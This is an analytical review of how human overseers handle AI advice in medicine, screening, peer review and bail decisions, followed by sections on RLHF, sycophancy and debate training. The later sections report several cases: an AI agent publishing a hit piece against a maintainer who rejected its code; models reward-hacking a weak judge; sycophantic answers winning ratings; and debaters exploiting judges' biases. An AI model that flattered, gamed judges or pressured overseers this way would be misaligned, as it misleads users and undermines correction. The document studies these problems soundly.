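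Expertise makes clinicians harder to mislead. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers assessed brain scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the AI. In the respiratory study, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points among physicians and by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training.

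Experts may also reject more of the AI's correct answers, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from three ear professors and four Barrett's experts. Confidence probably matters as well as skill. Rosbach and colleagues found that participants relied less on the AI if they had more experience or more confidence in their first estimates. Relying less on the AI when confident is reasonable only if confidence tracks accuracy, and it tracked accuracy poorly among the Barrett's examiners.

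Experienced clinicians are also less likely to ask for a second opinion. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a member of the research team playing the nurse. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior physicians. A hospital that lets the overseeing clinician decide when to ask for one will therefore tend to get fewer second opinions on its senior staff's decisions.

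The effect of answer order is less settled. Answering first protects clinicians from the immediate influence that Dratsch and colleagues found, but it leaves them with an answer to defend. If the software passes that answer to the AI, it can also bias the AI's answer. Seeing the AI's answer first had a small advantage in *From Tool to Teammate*, where the model outscored the physicians. With a weaker model, the same order could easily do harm, as it did in Agudo and colleagues' experiment with wrong advice about defendants.

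Time pressure makes people rely somewhat more on AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues set a ten-second limit for half of the images. Under the limit, the weight of the AI's estimate in the final answer rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the participant's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Harmful switches were no more frequent, with 19 in each condition, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. A countdown does not reproduce the interruptions and long queues of a crowded clinic, which may matter more.

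The intensive-care physicians had no time limit and resisted dangerous advice well. They recorded drug doses for a patient with sepsis, saw an AI's recommendation, and said whether they would stop the system from giving the recommended doses automatically. They stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, and they either stopped or asked for senior help with 92% of the unsafe ones. However, the researchers had made the unsafe doses extreme, and plausible wrong doses would be a harder test. Physicians looked more often at the AI's screen after an unsafe recommendation but not at the patient's chart or monitor, which suggests that they recognized the dose as absurd without investigating further.

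Whether clinicians should yield to an AI depends on its accuracy, but in a single case they can respond only to visible signs of that accuracy, such as a steady heat map or an obviously excessive dose. The AI's average accuracy can also mislead them. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) found that its model's advice was good overall but weaker in complex cases. Unaided physicians chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of those cases, so they might be most tempted to defer when the model is less reliable than usual.

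Most of these experiments also required clinicians to rule immediately. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, cardiologists were asked what they would do if an AI contradicted them about a patient's heart disease. They most often said they would order more tests, and many said they would ask a colleague. A further test can settle the question without anyone judging whose opinion was better, although it costs money and sometimes exposes the patient to risk. Experiments that don't allow further tests may overstate how often a disagreement ends in a wrong diagnosis, at least for conditions that can wait for another test.

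## Screening panels, courts, peer reviewers and editors: evidence from practice

In breast screening, disagreements between people and an AI can routinely go to a panel, and a biopsy eventually settles many of them. At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either notices something suspicious, a panel of two radiologists discusses the images and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. From April 2021 to June 2022, the ScreenTrustCAD trial added an AI system from Lunit as a third reader. The AI could send a mammogram to the panel even if both radiologists had called it normal.

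*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) examined what the panel did with flags from different readers. At least one reader flagged a mammogram for 5,489 of the 54,991 women.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Mammograms | Panel recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per recall | Cancers per flagged mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
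| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% | 9.7% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 28.3% |

The panel recalled women three times as often after a flag from one radiologist as after a flag from the AI alone. Yet the AI's flags led to the detection of about twice as many cancers per flagged mammogram. The two groups had only 28 cancers between them, so the difference in cancers per flagged mammogram could just possibly be due to chance, but the difference in cancers per recall is too large to be due to chance.

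The third and fourth rows are more striking. When two radiologists flagged a mammogram that the AI had passed as normal, the panel recalled 57% of the women, and only nine of the 360 had cancer. When the AI and one radiologist flagged a mammogram, the panel recalled 39%, and a quarter of them had cancer. The panel seems to have given too little weight to the AI's verdict, whether it was "suspicious" or "normal".

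Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that the gap remained when the researchers counted only invasive cancers, which were found in 13% of recalls after a flag from the AI alone and about 3% after a flag from one radiologist. Counting only invasive cancers matters because some of the growths that screening finds would never have become dangerous, and an AI could raise its yield by finding more of those.

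### Did the panel hold the AI to a stricter standard?

The Stockholm panel recalled fewer of the women the AI flagged and found cancer in more of those it recalled. A panel that demanded stronger evidence from the AI would produce this pattern, but so could a panel with a single standard for everyone.

Suppose the panel recalls every woman whose risk of cancer looks higher than 2%. Out of 1,000 mammograms that only the AI flags, 18 show a 50% risk, 28 show a 4% risk, and the rest fall below 2%. The panel therefore recalls 46 women and finds about ten cancers, a yield of 22%. Out of 1,000 mammograms that one radiologist flags, 142 show a 3.4% risk and the rest fall below 2%. The panel recalls those 142 women and finds about five cancers, a yield of 3.4%. These yields match those of the Stockholm trial, even though the panel applied the same 2% threshold to both groups.

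The yields are averages over all the women the panel recalled, while a threshold concerns those who only just qualify for recall. To compare thresholds, researchers would need to know the number of cancers among women just above and just below each one. They could also show panels the same mammograms and randomly attribute each flag to the AI or to a colleague. If panels recalled fewer women when they thought the flag came from the AI, the attributed source would be the reason.

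Dembrower and colleagues suggest why the two kinds of flag might differ. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they acknowledge that the AI may pick up signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. A panel that looks for the sign and can't see it has some reason to dismiss the flag, even if it trusts the AI in general.

The trial's main report, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), suggests another explanation. It argues that when only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the panel's members felt nudged towards "no recall" because they knew that two colleagues had already found nothing. In each of the table's first two rows, one of the three readers flagged the mammogram and two did not. But a panel that mostly ignores the AI sees two votes to none against recall when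 only the AI has flagged the mammogram, and one vote each way when only a radiologist has. Ignoring the AI was hard to justify in this trial, since it alone would have found 246 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists together, and would have flagged fewer women.

The panel was not fully independent either. The hospital chose its members by availability, and according to the 2023 report they were "not necessarily the same" as the original readers. If the hospital had picked two of the eleven participating radiologists at random for each panel, 35% of panels would have included at least one original reader. The real share depended on who was at work, and the published results do not separate panels with an original reader from those without. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, any original reader on the panel had already called it normal and was therefore a party to the dispute.

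Still, the panel did its main job of stopping false alarms. Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have increased the number of flagged mammograms by 21%, but after the panel's decisions, recalls would have fallen by 4% and cancers found would have risen by 4%. The number of cancers the panel missed is unknown, because nobody did a biopsy on the 1,800 women whom only the AI flagged and the panel did not recall.

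### What happened to the women whom panels did not recall

A British breast screening study followed women for more than three years. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reading old mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres. One used the verdicts of the two original human readers, and the other replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, then settled the disputed cases. They looked at the images first, then saw the AI's marks and the first reader's notes. Their rulings did not affect the women's care.

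The researchers knew which women were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Some cancers were found at the original screening, and others were found later, through symptoms or at the next screening. The table shows how often pairs overruled the AI after it recommended recall. The numbers of recommendations in the first two rows are estimated from percentages in the paper.

| Woman's eventual diagnosis | AI recommended recall | Pair overruled the AI |
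|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screening | about 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Cancer found later | about 105 | 80 (76%) |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

The pairs were very good at accepting the AI's recommendation when people had seen the cancer at the time. When people had missed the cancer, the pairs overruled the AI about as often as when the woman had no cancer. So they could not tell the AI's early catches from its false alarms, and the early catches were the main reason to want an AI's opinion.

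The pairs had similar difficulty with suspicions raised by people. When both first readers were human, arbitration dismissed about 60% of the false alarms and 59% of the later cancers that either reader had flagged. When one reader was the AI, arbitration dismissed 73% and 75%. The pairs' ability to tell these cancers from false alarms (*d′* in signal detection theory) was close to zero in both cases, and their bias towards rejection (*c*) was stronger when the AI was involved. The stronger bias is consistent with the pairs holding the AI to a stricter standard, although the cancers it flagged early may also have been fainter.

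Some of the 93 overruled cancers are poor examples of humans ignoring a correct AI, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 whose location the researchers knew. The pairs also had a good reason to doubt the AI, because they could compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, which the AI did not do. A shadow that has not changed in three years is usually, though not always, harmless. About three quarters of the overruled cancers had earlier images, compared with half of all the arbitrated cases that involved the AI.

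Accepting every AI recommendation would have added 93 women with cancer and 2,307 without it to the recalls, or about 25 false alarms for each cancer. The pairs' actual recalls had about four. But when a single radiologist flagged a mammogram, the Stockholm panel's recalls included 254 women without cancer and nine with it, or about 28 false alarms for each cancer. This comparison suggests that screening staff might accept more of the AI's recommendations if they tolerated as many false alarms per cancer from it as they already do from a colleague, but it does not establish a double standard, because the hospitals, AI systems and lengths of follow-up all differ.

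### Panels with and without the original readers

If having a prior position makes people resist the AI, panels that include the original readers should recall fewer of the women whom only the AI flagged. Three prospective studies used different kinds of panels. In Aberdeen, two or three senior readers from a pool of five reviewed every mammogram that the AI found suspicious but routine reading had not recalled (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). In Germany, both original readers and a programme director made the decision (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The German figures are the results of human reading plus AI minus those of human reading alone.

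| Study | Who decided | Mammograms only the AI wanted to pursue | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per flagged mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues, Stockholm | Two available radiologists | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0% |
| de Vries and colleagues, Aberdeen | Two or three senior readers | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 0.8% |
| Lehnen and colleagues, Germany | Both original readers and a director | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 1.2% |

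The panel with the most reason to defend an earlier answer was the most likely to recall women. Both German readers had called these mammograms unsuspicious, yet their panel acted on the AI's flags about four times as often as the other two panels. Part of the difference is that the German panel was more willing to recall women in general. It recalled 49% of the women whom at least one radiologist had flagged, compared with 35% in Stockholm. The director may also have made a difference, and the three programmes used different AI systems. Still, these results don't support the idea that removing the original readers is enough to make a panel take an AI's objection more seriously.

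Recalling more women did not noticeably increase the number of cancers found per flag either, but each study included only 10 to 19 cancers, so a considerable difference in yield could have gone undetected.

The Aberdeen panels' reluctance is harder to explain by caution about weak evidence, because they were told to recall women even for subtle changes that might point to cancer. They spent less than 30 seconds on the mammograms of 848 women (63%) and recalled only seven of them, three of whom had cancer. They usually dismissed a flag because they saw no notable change from earlier images. But they also corrected some human mistakes. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through routine arbitration, where a third reader had decided against recall without seeing the AI's opinion.

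### Readers who rule on an alert about their own reading

A larger German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), shows what radiologists do when AI directly contradicts them. The software gives no alert until a radiologist has marked a mammogram as unsuspicious. If the software rates that mammogram highly suspicious, it then shows an alert with the area marked, and the radiologist decides whether to change the verdict. This is ordinary oversight in which the radiologist's decision is recorded, but the radiologist is also judging a dispute about their own reading.

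The software showed this alert for 2,233 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That acceptance rate is far above the share of AI flags that any of the three panels recalled, but accepting an alert was a smaller step than recalling a woman, because it only sent the case to a consensus conference where colleagues would look at it again. The AI also raised alerts for only the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms, so they were much stronger evidence of cancer. At least 9% of the women whose alerts the radiologists saw had cancer, compared with about 1% in the three studies of AI-only flags.

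Nobody knows yet whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to see how many of the women were later diagnosed with cancer. Until then, nobody can calculate adoption or retention rates for these radiologists.

The study also exposed a weakness in letting overseers choose their tools. Radiologists could decide for each mammogram whether to use the software with AI. Some preferred to use it for the mammograms it had tagged "normal" and then switch to their old software for the rest, where no alert could appear. Their reasons were mostly practical, such as a missing zoom function and difficulty sharing annotations with colleagues who used the other program. As a result, the AI could not alert them during some of the readings where an alert would have mattered most.

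### Peer reviewers who could ignore the AI

A biopsy can check a screening judgment, but in peer review an AI can criticize judgments for which no such test exists. The trial of AI comments at the ICLR 2025 conference covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of the reviews for possible feedback, and the AI sent comments on 18,946 of them. It looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see the comments.

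Of the reviewers who received AI comments, 26.6% edited their reviews by more than a few characters, compared with 9.4% of the control group, who received none. The feedback therefore accounts for only about 17 percentage points of the 26.6%. The reviewers who revised adopted 12,222 suggestions, or between two and three each. Since the AI made three to four comments per review on average, that is probably about a fifth of all its suggestions.

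Machine-learning researchers who did not know which version was which rated the revised reviews as clearer and more informative than the originals. The revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, and a longer review can seem more informative without being more correct. The raters did not judge whether a reviewer had been fair to the paper. The AI never saw the scores that reviewers gave, and a changed score did not count as a revision. Reviewers who had received feedback were more likely to change their scores later, after the authors had replied, but the trial does not show whether the new scores were better.

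It would be a mistake to read the other 73% as a measure of bias. An unchanged review could mean that the reviewer:

- read a valid objection and dismissed it to avoid admitting a mistake;
- read a bad objection and rightly ignored it;
- agreed with the AI but had no time to rewrite anything;
- never opened the comment.

The trial gives some support to lack of time as an explanation, since reviewers who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to revise than those who submitted close to it or afterwards. Some of the objections were presumably bad, although nobody knows how many. Separate automatic tests blocked comments that were unconstructive, repeated the review or had the wrong format, but none checked whether an objection was true. An earlier step was supposed to remove inaccurate comments, but a language model performed that step too.

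Most of the comments also did not contradict the reviewer. A reviewer who wrote that a method was "not novel" might be asked to name the earlier work, and could add a reference without conceding anything. Comments about misunderstandings are much closer to a real dispute, because a reviewer who accepts one admits to missing part of the paper. A breakdown by type of comment would be more useful than the overall 27%. If independent experts also judged whether each of these comments was right, the trial's data would give an adoption rate and a retention rate.

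### Judges who override a risk score

In many American courts, a judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score based on facts such as age and criminal record, along with a recommendation that the judge can follow or override. Overrides are difficult to check because the records reveal only mistaken releases. A defendant who stays in jail has no chance to miss a court date or commit a new offence, so no one can tell from the records whether that person could have been released safely.

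Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this. Cases in the court they studied reached bail judges more or less at random, so the judges dealt with similar defendants, but some released many more than others. The lenient judges' records therefore help to estimate what would have happened if stricter judges had released more people. The researchers then compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, since a judge could otherwise look more accurate just by jailing more people.

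About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These are shares of judges, not of overrides. Judges in the better group were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to a striking event. This supports both sides of the legal argument about informed but partial judges, because local knowledge can improve a ruling but few of these judges used it well.

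An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to algorithms. The court randomly varied whether the judge saw a risk assessment. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, found that seeing the recommendation did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they looked at different algorithms and courts. A court that wants to limit overrides needs to know whether its own algorithm is better than its judges.

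Neither study shows how having already taken a position affects a judge's decision, because a bail judge normally sees the score before ruling and has at most an impression, with no recorded answer to retract. The judge does have a stake, since voters and newspapers may blame a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime, while nobody can prove that a particular detained person would have been harmless. There seem to be no data on outcomes when a second judge settles a disagreement between the first judge and the score.

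### Editors, appeals and involved administrators

Publishing's rules about who may decide a dispute mostly concern money and personal ties. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells editors to recuse themselves from decisions where they have a conflict of interest. An author who thinks a rejection was mistaken has a weaker claim to a different editor. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, has told them to have a declared procedure for appeals, but that advice does not require a different editor to hear the appeal, so a journal may let the editor who rejected a paper reconsider it. That editor already knows the paper and the referees' reports, and familiarity with the case is also the usual argument for letting trial judges reconsider their own sentences.

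Wikipedia separates the roles more strictly. Its administrators are volunteers who can delete pages and block other users. Under the English edition's policy, they should not use these powers in disputes they have been involved in as editors. An administrator who has dealt with a user or an article only in an administrative role does not count as involved, much as an opinion formed during a trial need not disqualify a judge. Involved administrators may still act in obvious cases such as blatant vandalism, where any reasonable administrator would do the same.

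The encyclopedia's rule on blocks is a better model for AI oversight. A blocked user can ask for a review, and the administrator who imposed the block can normally lift it alone. But the policy says that this administrator should not be the one to decline the request, because the purpose of the review is to get a third party's opinion.

A newspaper could treat an AI's corrections in the same way. An editor who agreed that a date was wrong would change it at once, but would have to pass the flag to a colleague to keep the original date. The colleague would see only the refusals, which limits the extra work. But this guards only against wrongly rejecting a correction. An editor who gave up a correct date because the AI sounded sure of itself would never need a second opinion, and would even have less paperwork. The rule therefore suits overseers who tend to keep their own answers, like the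 advised people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, better than those who tend to defer, like the judges in the COVID-19 consultancies.

None of these rules comes with evidence about its effect on accuracy. To measure that effect, a journal could randomly assign appeals to the original editor or a new one and have outside experts assess the decisions. Without such a comparison, the case for a separate editor rests on the laboratory evidence and the appearance of fairness.

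At least one AI agent has contested a rejection without a formal procedure for doing so. In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting program. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project wanted a human to be responsible for each contribution. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping, as Shambaugh describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

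Shambaugh had rejected the submission under a rule about who may contribute, and the project decides whether to keep such a rule. A second maintainer could therefore not have settled the dispute by testing whether the new code was faster. An objection can also give the judge a new stake in the dispute. Shambaugh had little to gain or lose from the original decision, but after the post his reputation was involved. Courts generally do not let litigants remove a judge by insulting them, since anybody could then get a different judge. A project that hands disputes to a new maintainer would need a similar safeguard, such as deciding in advance which rejections qualify for a second review.

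## What happens when such rulings are used to train AI models

A doctor who wrongly dismisses an AI's objection harms one patient. Raters make such rulings all day, and if a developer trains a model on many of them, the model may stop raising the objection with anybody.

### From ratings to reward

Developers of large language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

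1. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores corresponds to the odds that a rater would prefer one to the other.
3. The developer adjusts the original model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

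Raters see only a small sample of answers. The reward model scores the rest, so it extends any habit of the raters to questions they never saw.

Training can also turn a mild preference into a nearly fixed habit. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the original model gives each answer equally often. In the standard formula, training raises those odds to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so a fully trained model would give answer A 98% of the time. Developers want this effect when A is the better answer.

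### Why agreement pays

A rater who already has a view is a party to any answer that contradicts it, because approving the answer means accepting that the view was wrong. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and that raters are wrong on 30% of questions. They approve every answer that agrees with them, and they approve a correct contradiction 40% of the time. An honest model that always knows the right answer earns an average reward of

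0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82.

A model that always echoes the rater earns 1.0, despite being wrong 30% of the time.

The example assumes that raters always approve agreement, but the argument doesn't require this. If raters are wrong on a share *w* of questions, approve agreement with probability *g*, and approve correct contradictions with probability *A*, the echoing model leads by *w*(*g* − *A*). This lead is positive whenever raters approve agreement with their mistakes more often than corrections of them. Hiring better-informed raters shrinks the lead but can't reverse it. With raters who are wrong on only 5% of questions, the lead in this example is still three percentage points.

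A model would gain less from flattery if raters gave in more readily when it contradicted them. In the COVID-19 consultancies that Rahman and colleagues ran, judges kept 81% of their wrong answers when the AI agreed with them, and gave up 75% when it correctly contradicted them. At those rates the echoing model would lead by only about two points. But the same judges gave up half of their right answers when the AI wrongly contradicted them, so training on their verdicts would often reward persuasive falsehoods.

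The example also assumes that the model can infer what the rater thinks. It often can, because people state their opinion in the question or reveal it in the wording. Even without such clues, a model can learn which beliefs are popular. Suppose that 70% of raters believe a falsehood, and that raters always approve answers they agree with. They approve answers that contradict them 40% of the time when the answer is correct and 20% of the time when it is wrong. The truth then gets an approval rate of 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.4) = 0.58, while the falsehood gets 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.76. With the same 40% and 20% rates, a falsehood gets more approval than the truth once more than about 57% of raters believe it.

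A developer can remove much of the incentive to echo the asker by having someone else rate the answer. Suppose that both people are wrong 30% of the time, independently of each other, and that the model has access only to the asker's view. Echoing the asker now scores about 0.71, because the second person often disagrees with the asker, while honesty still scores 0.82. The second rater also has opinions, but the model can't tailor its answers to them. The benefit shrinks if the two people share misconceptions, and disappears if they always agree.

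### Evidence that people reward agreement

Early evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of task. It also found that people comparing AI answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, cite this work as an example of the "fragile, shallow alignment" that training on human ratings produces.

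*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers disputes in which the user is a party, such as quarrels with a friend or partner. It reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. A developer who trains on user satisfaction would therefore reward the model for taking the user's side.

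In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings usually came from the person whose opinion the answer had confirmed or contradicted. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account does not isolate the effect of the ratings. The update had also done well in small trials with users, who were again judging answers to their own questions.

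### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that don't

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists several ways raters could introduce systematic error into a training signal, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention and cognitive biases. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, also names biased and context-sensitive judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

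More data helps with random error but not with errors that raters share. If each of 101 raters has an independent 40% chance of misjudging an answer, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each rater instead has a 60% chance of sharing a false belief and voting accordingly, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Adding raters makes either result more certain, and training then makes the model favour the majority's answer more strongly than the raters did.

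Raters' idiosyncratic beliefs cancel out if the model must give everyone the same answer. But a model that adapts to each rater can get top ratings from all of them, even if no two raters are wrong about the same question. The raters all tend to approve what they already believe, and collecting more ratings only measures that tendency more precisely.

The UK AISI agenda asks whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to confident raters. This would help if confidence tracked accuracy. But in the COVID-19 debates, confident judges were harder to correct, so favoring confident raters could also give more weight to the mistakes that are hardest to fix.

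### Training with a critic

On some tasks, raters cannot tell whether an answer is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that direct training on human feedback is insufficient for such tasks because a rater's approval does not show that an answer is correct. Debate might help by giving the judge reasons to reject a wrong answer, even one the judge likes.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a model on competition-style mathematics problems using RLAIF, which is reinforcement learning with an AI judge instead of human raters. The model was comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved only 67% of the held-out problems by itself. In the baseline, the judge saw the model's solution and decided whether the final answer was correct.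 In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose comments the judge read before deciding. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so a solution that won six votes earned 0.75 for the solver and 0.25 for the critic. The researchers used the correct answers to measure accuracy, but not to reward the model.

In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which is known as reward hacking. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy held up. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% in training that rewarded correct answers directly.

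The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key could not see when accuracy had peaked and so would not know when to stop training. Part of this advantage may come from slower training, since the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the debate stable. Slower training would also delay reward hacking, though it would not obviously raise peak accuracy.

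The critic could also exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also restricted what an honest critic could explain. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026) in which accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They also tried rewarding the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. That worked slowly, perhaps because the judge was "too noisy and stubborn".

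*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how accurate the rewards would be but did not train a model. A strong model proposed and defended solutions to 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the critic improved the judge's score for recognizing both correct and incorrect solutions.

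| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 29% | 15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 |

With a simpler set of instructions, the first gain fell to 7.3 points. The last two results could easily be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer incorrect solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This helps training more than rejecting fewer correct solutions would, because approving an incorrect solution teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

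Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge, and judges checked the solution much less often once the critic had given its opinion, which they treated as testimony and summarized. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers added a mathematics task and now describe the condition for a critic to help as a minimum level of judge capability.

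A judge can check programs, puzzles and mathematics problems using what they contain, and these judges had no earlier answer to defend. Human raters who hold a false belief are a harder case. In the technology debates that Carro and colleagues ran, most judges with a false belief still chose the wrong answer after hearing both sides. Those judges would have rewarded a debater arguing for the truth less than its opponent, so training on their verdicts alone would have favoured the false answer.

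### Judges who respond to style

Judges with no earlier opinion can also reward the wrong debater. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to each judge one AI debate about a detective story. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias, by making them longer, adding jargon or logical fallacies, or using people's tendency to rely on whatever they hear first.

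These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way, so less carefully selected manipulations might have a smaller effect.

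A gain of about eight points could be enough to make training reward false accusers more often than truthful ones. Judges named the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful debater spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. If the two groups were about equal in size, the truthful debater won roughly 52% of debates. A false accuser who gained 8.6 points would then win about 57%. In actual training, though, both debaters would have a reason to learn the same tricks, and Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides used them.

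The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the large gap between 63% and 41% may come from the first pair of stories being easier rather than from speaking order.

Only 30% of judges could say afterwards which side had used a manipulative style. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Spotting the manipulation may have protected them, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been more willing to call it manipulative.

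Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias because they could not easily create it through text alone. Their judges knew nothing about the suspects beforehand, so the experiment shows how independent judges go wrong, not how judges who are parties to the dispute do. A debater facing a judge with a known opinion could use these techniques and also appeal to that opinion. Nobody has yet measured their combined effect.

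### Several judges, and questions that all of them get wrong

A developer could pool several judges' verdicts before using them as a reward. The classic argument for pooling is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that voters are competent and independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. A majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty.

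AI judges' errors are far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate within juries from a single model family. On one test, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 juries and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax juries, where 1 would mean that all jurors err together. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent either. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

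A formula in the same study shows that extra jurors add little when their errors are strongly correlated. With *K* jurors and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of the jury's average error is (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)/*K* times that of one juror. With ρ at 0.7, seven jurors reduce the variance only as much as about 1.35 independent jurors would, and adding more jurors can never raise that figure above 1.43.

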